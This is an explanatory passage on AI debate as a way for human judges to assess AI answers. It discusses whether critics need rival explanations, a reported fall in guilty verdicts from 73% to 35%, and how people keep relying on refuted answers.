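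How much a judge needs a rival explanation probably depends on the question. A fire must have had a cause, so anyone who stops believing the chemicals caused it is left without an explanation. A judge who finds a false line of arithmetic can simply reject it and wait for a new solution. Asking an AI system why a company's sales fell is more like asking about the fire. On such questions, people may hold on to a refuted answer until they hear another.

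Requiring every critic to provide a rival answer would still be risky. If rival answers led judges to reject many more right answers along with the wrong ones, critics would win more debates but judges could be wrong more often. The fall in guilty verdicts from 73% to 35% cannot show whether this would happen, because the experiment had no true answers. To find out, researchers would have to give people answers that the researchers know to be right or wrong, and compare three versions of the same critique: an objection alone, one with an explanation of the mistake, and one with a rival answer.

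The research on corrections also suggests that people may still rely on a report they remember was false, so a judge could correctly vote against an AI's answer and afterwards act as though it were true. This does no harm in training, where only the vote affects the reward. It matters more to someone who reads a debate about a medical diagnosis, agrees that the diagnosis is wrong, and then has to decide what to do with no other diagnosis to consider.
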